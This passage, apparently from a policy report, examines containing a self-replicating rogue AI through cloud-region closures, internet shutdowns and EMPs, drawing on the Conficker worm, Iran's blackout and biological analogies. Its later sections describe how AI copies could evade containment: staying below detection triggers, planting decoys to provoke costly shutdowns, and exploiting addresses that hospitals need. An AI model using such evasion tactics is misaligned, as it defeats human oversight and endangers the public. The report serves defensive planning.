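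### Closing cloud regions

Gruetzemacher expects that, of the infrastructure an AI system needs, shutting down data centres would cause the least harm and shutting down power would cause the most. A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area where a company rents out computers. Closing a region stops every copy running there, including those nobody has recognised. It works best against a large model that needs data-centre hardware and has no effect on copies in homes and offices.

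The company can shut down a region remotely as long as the AI system hasn't taken over the software that manages the region. Otherwise, staff have to switch the machines off on site. Cutting the district's electricity is a poor substitute, because it would black out nearby homes while large data centres usually have batteries and diesel generators, often with enough fuel for a day or more.

Restarting a data centre can take much longer than shutting it down. In September 2025, a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon led to more than 600 public systems going offline, most of them because staff switched them off as a precaution. Two weeks later, most of the systems were still down. Before an incident, officials should find out which hospitals and payment systems depend on the data centres in each region and whether they could switch to data centres elsewhere.

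### Cutting off a country

A country that disconnects from the internet can keep foreign copies out, but copies already inside can still spread over domestic networks. Disconnection therefore makes most sense early, when a country has few copies or none.

Iran provides an example of a long disconnection, though one unrelated to AI. Its government cut most internet access on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli attacks began, and kept it off until 26 May, according to *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026). Rudaw reported that by April the shutdown was already the longest nationwide blackout on record.

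Several estimates of the cost of Iran's internet shutdowns fall between $30 million and $40 million a day, but they don't all measure the same thing. Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce gave that range for direct damage and put indirect damage at $70–80 million a day, according to RFE/RL. The communications minister estimated that an earlier blackout, in January, cost about $38 million a day. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) explains that this figure covered the whole digital economy, including side effects, and that the minister put the damage to the core of the digital economy at only a tenth of that. The monitoring group NetBlocks, which models the immediate loss of economic output, estimated more than $37 million a day, the University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can't afford to shut down the internet forever* reports.

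These figures are less reliable than their agreement suggests. bne IntelliNews' *Iran’s internet curbs cost digital economy $1bn since late February* (2026) quotes the industry official Abbas Ashtiani as estimating losses of $30–35 million a day, while Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock* quotes him as saying $10–15 million. Both give a total of about $1 billion, but over 50 days the higher range comes to at least $1.5 billion and the lower one to at most $750 million.

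Iran's economy produces roughly $1 billion a day, so a direct loss of $30–40 million a day is 3–4% of output. The same share of the American economy would be about $3 billion a day. The American loss would probably be higher, because Iran kept a domestic network running and American companies depend more on the internet. Costs may also rise the longer a shutdown lasts. During the January blackout, Iran's government said many online businesses could not survive more than three weeks without a connection, according to SBS.

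Other large outages also give a sense of scale. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated the losses from the Amazon outage in the table, and the insurer Parametrix estimated those from CrowdStrike's faulty security update. The blackout figure comes from the official US–Canadian inquiry.

| Event | What stopped | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon cloud failure, October 2025 | Services using one region, for about 15 hours | $38–581 million in insured losses |
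| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | 8.5 million Windows computers | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies |
| North American blackout, August 2003 | Power for 50 million people, for up to four days in places | $4–10 billion in the United States |

Power cuts can cause deaths as well as financial losses. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated in *Lights Out* that the 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone.

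Iran's disconnection was incomplete. Internet traffic stayed below 1% of its earlier level for most of the shutdown, yet bitcoin activity rose from about 20% of its usual level to more than 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026). A bitcoin transaction uses very little data, so this doesn't show that many people were online. But copies of an AI system could also need very little data if they only had to exchange short instructions. Even a 13-gigabyte set of weights would download in about 17 minutes over a 100-megabit-per-second satellite connection.

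Satellites may soon make national disconnection much less effective. On 30 September, Iran's deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if the satellite service Starlink became widespread, the state would have to cut electricity to keep people offline in a crisis. Even that might not be enough, since a satellite terminal can run on a battery or a generator.

### Shutting down the whole internet

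Vermeer considers only responses that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice. A global internet shutdown would aim to stop a rogue AI from copying itself further and its copies from coordinating. The study examines three ways to shut down the internet.

One way to shut down the internet is to stop routing traffic. The internet consists of many separate networks that exchange announcements of which addresses they can reach. If the largest providers all withdrew these announcements at about the same time, almost the entire internet would become unreachable. But most of these providers are probably outside the United States, and there is no published list of them. Monitoring systems might also treat the withdrawal as a fault and automatically reverse it. A capable AI could try to set up other routes through smaller networks it controlled.

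Another option is to shut down the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine of these organisations are based in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so the American government would need to persuade only a few allies. However, most lookups would keep working for about a day because many other computers store recent answers. In that time, an AI population that doubles every 40 minutes could double 36 times if it had enough hosts.

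Shutting down the domain name system would also hurt people more than the AI. People rely on names because they don't remember numerical addresses, and hospitals and power companies would lose services they depend on. Copies of the AI could save the addresses they need, including one another's, and so stay in contact.

The third approach is to disconnect the physical links. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of internet traffic between continents, and many networks connect to each other at buildings called exchange points. There are more than 1,500 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables. Vermeer considers complete disconnection impossible in any useful time, but thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would still work.

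A partial disconnection might still slow a system that has to send its weights to each new host, since the remaining links would be slower and more crowded. It would be less effective at slowing copies that already have a model nearby. All three approaches would contain the AI without removing it, so people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

### Electromagnetic pulses

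Vermeer also considers setting off nuclear explosions high above the Earth, so that their electromagnetic pulses destroy the computers and power supplies that a rogue AI needs. The study is largely a check on other people's proposals. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

The pulse damages equipment by creating high voltages in wires. At the pulse's peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small components connected to it, and longer wires would pick up more. But a building with metal siding and no windows weakens the field tenfold, and many modern devices have some protection against voltage surges. Without setting off a real pulse, nobody can know how much equipment would fail.

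Each explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field would exceed 75% of its peak over only about 100,000. Covering the mainland United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, which would give the AI time to react.

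Vermeer argues that the option makes sense only if the pulses disable enough equipment, there are enough suitable weapons, the attack harms the AI more than humanity, and other nuclear powers don't retaliate. The last two conditions are especially doubtful. Large data centres may be among the better-shielded targets, while power grids are more exposed, so the pulses could cut off a country's electricity while an AI kept running on generators. Other governments might see the launch as the start of a nuclear war. A dormant copy on an unplugged disk would also have a good chance of surviving.

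Vermeer concludes that electromagnetic pulses may not be viable. If defenders know which data centres are running the AI, cutting the power to those sites would do far less damage than a pulse. If they don't know, they can't tell whether the pulses have worked.

### How long a shutdown has to last

Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat "essentially resets the clock". Suppose a shutdown begins when there are 10,000 copies and stops all copying. The number of copies then falls only as fast as defenders remove them. The table for this example uses the earlier rough cost of $3 billion a day for the United States.

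| Daily removal rate | Copies left after one week | Time until fewer than one is left on average | Cost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | Never | No limit |
| 0.1 | About 5,000 | 92 days | $276 billion |
| 0.3 | About 1,200 | 31 days | $93 billion |
| 0.5 | About 300 | 18 days | $54 billion |

With a removal rate of 0.3, a one-week shutdown would cost $21 billion and leave about 1,200 copies. If these then doubled every 1.6 days, there would be 10,000 again in about five days. The shutdown would therefore gain defenders about 12 days, which might be worth the money if they used the time to patch the flaws the system had exploited. If they removed no copies during the shutdown, they would gain only a week, and the AI might return with more information about how people respond.

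These figures are optimistic because they use the same removal rate with and without the internet. When Iran blocked encrypted connections in earlier shutdowns, it sometimes disrupted company email and staff login codes. Response teams use the same tools, so they would need radios, printed contact lists, and removal software already stored on site.

Officials can also lift one measure while keeping another. Gruetzemacher suggests that if officials had stopped an AI by cutting the power, they could disconnect the networks before restoring it. Hospitals and water pumps would have electricity again, but any copies of the AI that restarted couldn't spread far.

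### Preparing people to live through a shutdown

Leaders may refuse to order a necessary shutdown if they expect it to leave people without food or medicine. Players in the exercise that Smith and colleagues ran at RAND wanted to take emergency measures but didn't know what the wider economic and social effects would be. Gruetzemacher therefore argues that governments should make shutdowns easier to survive, so that leaders will be willing to order them.

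Food seems the best place to start preparing for a shutdown, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after global catastrophes. Gruetzemacher says no state has acted on this research. Medicine and energy supplies also need attention, especially natural gas in cold countries in winter. Much of this preparation would also help in a storm, war or ordinary cyberattack, so governments could find it worthwhile even if they don't believe in rogue AI.

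Gruetzemacher also expects preparation to deter some AI systems. An AI that knows people can survive for a month without the internet has more reason to believe they would switch the internet off. Deterrence could work on a system that weighs its chances before acting, but not on a worm that follows its instructions whatever happens.

Gruetzemacher would require two people to authenticate themselves physically before a power plant could restart after an emergency shutdown. This would make it harder for an AI to undo the shutdown by using stolen passwords or deceiving one employee.

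### Mistakes and abuse

A government that has prepared well for shutdowns will probably order more unnecessary ones, because a shutdown that does less damage is worth ordering on weaker evidence. This may be acceptable if it lets the government act in time against a real threat, but only if shutdowns are easy to reverse. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the affected computers by hand, which took days.

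Gruetzemacher wants automatic circuit breakers to disconnect by default if anyone compromises them. This stops an AI from quietly disabling them, but an attacker could also cause a shutdown by tampering with one. The default is reasonable for a single data centre, but for a national power grid, a shutdown could be exactly what the attacker wanted.

Governments can also misuse these powers. Iran's January blackout began during mass protests, and the digital rights group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. A government that wanted to silence opponents could claim to be fighting an AI, and people without a connection would struggle to check the claim. In two of RAND's exercises, players raised civil rights concerns about building shutdown switches into many connected products.

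Shutdown powers would be harder to abuse if rules limited who can order a shutdown and for how long, and required the government to show its evidence to a court or an independent technical body within a day or two. The evidence might be too sensitive to publish, but someone outside the government should see it. Keeping emergency calls and news websites running would also make abuse harder, though each exception leaves a route that copies of the AI might use.

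### Why one country can't do it alone

A country that removed every copy of the AI at home would still be at risk when it reconnected to countries that hadn't. Removing copies there without permission would violate those countries' sovereignty, as Gruetzemacher notes. Even a shutdown order that the United States gave only to its own companies could cut off foreign hospitals and banks, and other governments might mistake it for an attack.

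Vermeer therefore wants governments to coordinate before a crisis. With plans in place, many countries could take smaller local measures at about the same time, instead of one country attempting something drastic with little chance of success.

As a first step, the United States and China agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, they announced a regular dialogue and a direct channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

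A channel is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. The two countries should test the AI channel regularly and agree on what counts as an incident. They could also agree to warn each other before taking any measure that would disrupt the other's networks.

Other efforts include more countries but commit them to little, and none obliges a country to shut anything down. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António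 Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (Al Jazeera, 2026).

### Why a country might stay silent

Shared alerts depend on countries being willing to report bad news, and governments have often punished countries that report outbreaks. South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus to the WHO on 24 November 2021. Within days, Britain, the United States and many other countries restricted travel from southern Africa. Dutch laboratories then found the variant in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before the bans began. South Africa's government complained that the bans punished it for detecting the variant quickly.

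The International Health Regulations are meant to discourage unnecessary travel restrictions. Countries that significantly restrict travel must give the WHO their public health reasons within 48 hours. The WHO can ask them to reconsider, but it can't make them lift the restrictions.

If a country reports a self-replicating AI system, others might block its internet traffic and foreign customers might leave its cloud companies. Suppose reporting early would cost the country $500 million, while staying silent for a week would cost it $100 million and everyone else $5 billion. The country would save $400 million by staying silent. The others could pay it that much to report and still be far better off, but they would have to promise the money in advance.

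Blocking a network early might stop the spread, so other countries can't reasonably promise never to block a reporting country's traffic. But they could promise to block only the hosts or services involved where possible, and to lift broader blocks after a few days unless new evidence justified them. They could also give priority for technical help to countries that report early, and impose broader restrictions on any they catch hiding an outbreak.

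## How an opponent can adapt to the policy itself

Every search, barrier and trigger gives an opponent something to adapt to. How fast it adapts depends on what causes the change. Viruses and pests change because the variants that survive a defence go on to reproduce. Ordinary malware changes when its author writes a new version. An AI system might also predict what defenders will do and change its behaviour first.

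| Source of the change | Speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among variants | Several generations | Needs variants that already differ |
| A human author | Days to weeks | The new version has to reach the copies |
| The system's own planning | Possibly before the defence starts | Needs a correct guess about the policy |

### Rabbits, rats and malaria tests

In 1950 Australia introduced the myxoma virus to kill its wild rabbits, and the original strain killed about 99.8% of those it infected. Kerr, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, explain that somewhat milder strains spread better because infected rabbits lived longer, which gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus. The mildest strains spread less well because the rabbits' immune systems soon controlled them. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports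 that slightly milder strains dominated within two years, even though people kept releasing the lethal one.

The rabbits also evolved resistance to the virus. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, a test strain of myxoma virus that had killed 90% of rabbits killed only 26% seven generations later. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023) compiles 45 years of such tests. Resistance rose quickly for ten years, hardly changed for another ten to fifteen, and rose again after Australia introduced fleas that spread the virus. Meanwhile the virus had become more dangerous again. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* describes strains from the 1990s, some of which killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original strain had.

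A population can evolve to evade a test, just as it can evolve to resist a poison. Most rapid malaria tests in Africa detect a particular protein, but some parasites lack the gene for it. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* shows that these parasites were already in Ethiopia in 2009, before the tests were widely used there. Once health workers began treating people who tested positive, parasites that the test missed had an advantage. *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* estimates from a survey of 12,572 people that the tests would miss 9.7% of cases. *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum* reports that 21 of 26 infected patients at one hospital in Eritrea carried parasites without the gene.

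Rats can adapt within a lifetime. A rat that survives a fast-acting poison often avoids the bait afterwards, which pest controllers call bait shyness. Warfarin avoided this problem because it takes days to make a rat ill, so the rat doesn't connect the illness with the meal. But some rats could survive warfarin, and by 1958 resistant rats had appeared on Scottish farms. Drug resistance spreads among bacteria in much the same way.

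Selection has less variation to act on when copies of an AI system have identical weights, but their notes, instructions and harnesses can still differ. The rabbits took about seven years to go through seven generations, while the Toronto worm would take about 16 days at its estimated 2.3 days per new copy.

### Conficker and the list of addresses

The Conficker worm shows how fast human authors can respond to a defence. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched on 23 October 2008, but many owners hadn't installed the patch. When the worm appeared on 20–21 November, the number of infected computers probing one research institute's monitoring network rose within 15 hours from about 3,000 to 115,000 an hour.

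Every day, each infected computer calculated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them all for new instructions. Whoever wrote the worm only had to register one. Researchers soon worked out how the worm made its lists, so they could calculate the same addresses and register them first.

The security company FireEye had already tried this in 2008 against Srizbi, a network of infected computers that sent spam. FireEye kept Srizbi's operators out for about two weeks, but then ran short of money and they regained control. The early work against Conficker was just as fragile. In *Conficker Summary and Review*, Piscitello (2010), who worked for ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, reports that one small company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 addresses a day, at first at its own expense.

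In early February 2009, ICANN, Microsoft, researchers, law enforcement and the companies that run domains such as .com met in Atlanta and agreed to share the work. ICANN waived its fees, and China agreed to block the addresses under its own domain. By the time the Conficker Working Group announced itself on 12 February, it had registered every address for the next ten days. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of Conficker's author.

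A new version came out four days later.

| Version | First seen | Addresses per day | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | 250 | The original worm |
| B | 29 December 2008 | 250 | Spread through USB sticks and weak passwords |
| B++ | 16 February 2009 | 250 | Could receive updates without calling an address |
| C | Late February 2009 | 50,000 | Copies could update one another directly |
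| E | 7 April 2009 | None | Installed spam software and fake antivirus |

Version C, which Microsoft calls D, was due to start using its longer list on 1 April. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) dates the version's discovery to 4 March, which left the group four weeks to prepare. The addresses were spread over about 110 domains, most of them national, and ICANN had never tried to coordinate an emergency response with all the national operators. Some operators would not block addresses without a court order, and Piscitello points out that even a day's delay matters when the list changes daily.

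A longer list also makes mistakes more likely. Suppose each address has a one in 10,000 chance of being missed on a given day. The chance of missing at least one that day is 2.5% with 250 addresses and over 99% with 50,000. Piscitello concludes that this kind of blocking "does not scale". The longer list also limited the worm's author, because each computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses. Only about 1% of the computers would contact a given missed address that day, though they could then pass the update to others.

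The group made its worst mistakes with the shorter list. In March it missed two or three addresses, and nearly a million computers upgraded to version C. But it blocked all of the new addresses on 1 April, and nothing happened that day. About a week later, version E reached the computers through their direct connections to each other, which the blocks didn't cover.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people paid $50 to $100 for the fake antivirus program. In 2011, police arrested several people connected with the scheme. Version E deleted itself on 3 May 2009 and left version C running.

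### What the working group thought of its own work

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 of the working group's members. They considered their greatest success to be that the worm's author never regained control of most of the infected computers. The review attributes this mainly to cooperation from ICANN and the national domain operators, who made it possible to block addresses around the world.

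Members were much more critical of the effort to clean up infected computers, which one called an "absolute failure". A year after the worm appeared, versions A and B were still on at least five million machines. Asghari and colleagues found nearly a million still infected after six years. National centres set up to help owners clean their computers had made no visible difference, and the infections disappeared more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP.

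The group also depended on volunteers, many of whom had other full-time jobs and little time to double-check the lists. The group never decided how the effort would end. When members were asked what advice they would have given themselves a year earlier, the most common answer was to prepare for a longer campaign.

The author could write a new version within days, but most copies never received it because the group had blocked their only way of getting updates. This limit applies much less to an AI system whose copies can each change their own plans. Defenders can still stop copies from sharing what they learn, but every copy they cut off can keep adapting on its own.

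### A fixed trigger and a random inspection

Suppose owners follow a policy of disconnecting a network when they find five copies of an AI system on it. A system with this information can keep four copies on each of 1,000 networks and run 4,000 copies without setting off the trigger. Lowering the trigger to one copy would prevent this, but then every mistaken detection would disconnect a network. Adding up the counts from all the networks would be better, provided that owners find and report small numbers of copies.

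Defenders can also inspect networks at random, whether or not anything looks wrong. Let q be the chance that they thoroughly search a particular network on a particular day, and suppose for now that a search finds every copy there. Let a day's use of one copy be worth 1 to the system. If a search finds n copies, the system loses all of them, and each costs c to replace. It also loses a fixed amount F, because the passwords and notes on that network lead defenders to copies elsewhere. The system gains n a day by staying and expects to lose q(cn + F), so it does better to leave if

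q > n/(cn + F)

With c = 10 and F = 60, four copies are not worth keeping if q is above 4%. A q of 4% means searching about 40 of the 1,000 networks each day.

These values are invented, but the formula shows why the trigger is still useful. Without it, the system could keep 100 copies in each network, and q would have to exceed 9.4%. The trigger keeps the groups small, and because the fixed loss F matters more to a small group than to a large one, random inspection then makes these groups a net loss for the system.

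The inspections have to be unpredictable. Searching each network every 25th day takes the same effort as searching a random 4% of networks each day, but the copies could leave the day before. If a search has only an even chance of finding the copies, defenders need to inspect twice as often. Inspection is much less effective against a system that doesn't weigh its losses. If such a system takes five days to refill a cleared network, inspecting 4% of networks a day reduces its numbers by only about a sixth.

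Defenders could randomize the trigger. For example, they could secretly draw a number from one to five for each network and escalate once the system has that many copies there. A system with four copies on a network would then have an 80% chance of having already reached the trigger.

### Provoking a shutdown

An opponent may try to make defenders overreact by leaving false signs of copies on many networks until a government orders a costly shutdown. Its aim could be to do harm through the shutdown or to make officials reluctant to act the next time.

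Decoys can also stop a government from acting even when it calculates correctly. In the earlier example, a $1 billion shutdown was worth ordering at a 5% chance of a real threat, but not below 3.3%. If the opponent doubles the number of alarms by adding decoys, the chance that any given alarm is real falls to 2.5%, and officials should no longer order the shutdown.

Defenders may also harm bystanders by responding predictably. Conficker's lists sometimes included addresses that already belonged to somebody else. One belonged to Southwest Airlines, which redirected it to the working group's servers before 13 March, when millions of infected computers were due to contact it. In a few other cases, the group shut down a legitimate website by mistake and had to restore it. These clashes happened by chance, but an AI system could exploit a policy of blocking every address it uses by deliberately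 using one that a hospital needs.

An opponent may only need to distract the defenders. Some members of the group suspected that the 50,000 addresses were a "red herring" meant to use up their time while the copies updated one another directly. Another member told the Rendon Group that Zeus, a different piece of criminal malware, had grown so large partly because everyone was working on Conficker.

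A sensible defence is to require stronger evidence for more disruptive measures. A suspicious file might be enough to start a search, while a regional shutdown should require that investigators have captured running copies on several networks. To fake that evidence, the opponent would have to sacrifice something close to real copies, which defenders could then study. A response team should also keep some staff off the main incident so they can watch for a second one.

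### Removing only the noisy copies

Defenders can make a population harder to find by removing the copies that are easiest to find. Suppose 10 of 1,000 copies happen to be hard to find. The population doubles before each search, and each search removes only 10% of those copies but 90% of the others.

| Search | Copies removed | Copies left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,784 | 216 |
| 2 | 360 | 72 |
| 3 | 78 | 66 |
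| 4 | 26 | 107 |
| 5 | 24 | 189 |

The population almost triples between the third search and the fifth, without any copy needing to plan anything. A team that measures its progress by the number of copies it removes would think it was winning throughout.

Kerr and colleagues suggest that something similar may have happened on European rabbit farms, where destroying rabbits with obvious myxomatosis may have favoured strains whose signs looked like an ordinary bacterial infection. This remains a hypothesis, but blood tests and virus samples indicate that many cases on commercial farms go unrecognised.

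Random inspection also helps here if it uses different methods from the routine search. If thorough inspections keep finding copies that the usual detector missed, defenders should replace the detector before most of the remaining copies can evade it. Once most can, the detector will raise few alarms and may seem to have worked.

### What to publish and what to hide

Deterrence requires publicity, because a response can't deter a system that has no information about it. But publishing the policy also reveals its triggers to the system. Gruetzemacher borrows the escalation ladder from nuclear strategy, where it was partly a way to signal resolve. The AI version is mainly meant to keep the response proportionate and specify who must authorise each step. Gruetzemacher also warns that a system that predicts people will soon replace it may take large risks anyway, so publicity won't deter every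 opponent.

Conficker's author appeared to follow published research closely. Version B used an encryption method that researchers had made public barely two months earlier. By late March 2009, the working group's main mailing list had at least 300 members, and some worried that the author was reading it. The group started making decisions on smaller lists and asked for part of a technical paper on the worm to be withheld.

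Secrecy had drawbacks too. One researcher who wanted to help stayed outside the official group for more than a month. The group also relied on work published by outsiders, including an early analysis of the worm by SRI International, a research institute that had not yet joined.

Defenders can publish the rules and hide the random draws. Tax authorities do this when they announce random audits but don't say whom they will audit. An escalation policy could publicly state who may order each step, how often inspections take place, how a system can surrender and what has to happen before a restart. The list of networks due for inspection, the randomly drawn triggers and the exact signs used for detection would stay secret. An independent body should be able to see the secret parts, since a government could otherwise use them to hide abuse.

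Even so, some secrets will leak. Cryptographers design their systems to stay secure when an opponent knows everything except the key, which is easy to replace. Defenders could similarly plan to replace their triggers and inspection lists at short notice. Before publishing a policy, they could also have a capable model on an isolated network look for gaps in it.

### Why adaptation may fall short

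Hiding slows replication, because a copy that spreads cautiously produces fewer copies and one that stays dormant produces none. A system that keeps four copies in each network also limits its size, which may be much better for everyone else than unlimited growth.

Staying just below a trigger also requires coordination. Suppose the trigger is five copies in one network, and copies settle independently in 1,000 networks, with an average of four in each. About 37% of the networks would then have five or more and set off the trigger. Keeping that share to 1% would require an average of about 1.3, so the system could run only about 1,300 copies. Copies that communicate could do better, but defenders could look for their messages. Such coordination is possible, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised themselves through a message board.

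Many systems won't plan that far ahead. Guan and colleagues note that models small enough for a single GPU may repeat an attack that has already failed, or lose track of a password before they need it. A good harness makes up for some of these weaknesses, as their worm showed. But none of the replication experiments tested whether a system could read a containment policy and plan around it.

Human authors make mistakes too. Conficker's author wrote 1 April into version C, so defenders knew how long they had to prepare. After version E, the author seems to have given up on the worm, even though millions of computers were still infected. The Rendon Group suggests that the attention may have scared the author off.

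These are good reasons not to assume a perfect opponent, but they give weaker support for relying on a defence that works only against a careless one. A capable model could replace the small models, and copies can learn from each other's failures.

### Which rules survive

Early action matters even more against an opponent that learns. By late December 2008, Conficker had infected an estimated 1 to 1.5 million computers, but large-scale coordination among defenders didn't begin until the end of January. By then the worm's author had already released version B, which had new ways to spread.

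Independent barriers remain valuable, but defenders have to check that they are independent, because an adaptive opponent will look for a weakness they share. If two barriers each stop 90% of attempts, only 1% get through both when the barriers fail for unrelated reasons, but up to 10% do when the same stolen password opens both.

The rule against standing down early also holds. The working group had to keep blocking addresses because computers with versions A and B of Conficker would still have accepted new instructions. By the time the Rendon Group finished its review, some national operators had said they would stop blocking version C's addresses. Infected computers can be a danger even after the malware's author has abandoned them. Asghari and colleagues found that some computers with Conficker also had another kind of malware, GameoverZeus.

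Three other common rules need replacing.

| Rule that fails | Why it fails | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at a fixed number of copies | The system can stay just below it | Combine counts, inspect at random and vary the trigger |
| Treat the reproduction number as constant | Copies can slow down or change methods | Estimate it again after every measure |
| Take silence as a sign of absence | Copies can stop doing whatever the detector looks for | Use searches that don't rely on the copies' activity |

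An opponent's silence is less safe than the Conficker case suggests. Conficker's author sent nothing new after April 2009, but the infected computers kept contacting the blocked addresses, so defenders could count them for years. Copies of an AI system might notice that nobody was answering and stop making contact, and defenders could then no longer count them this way.
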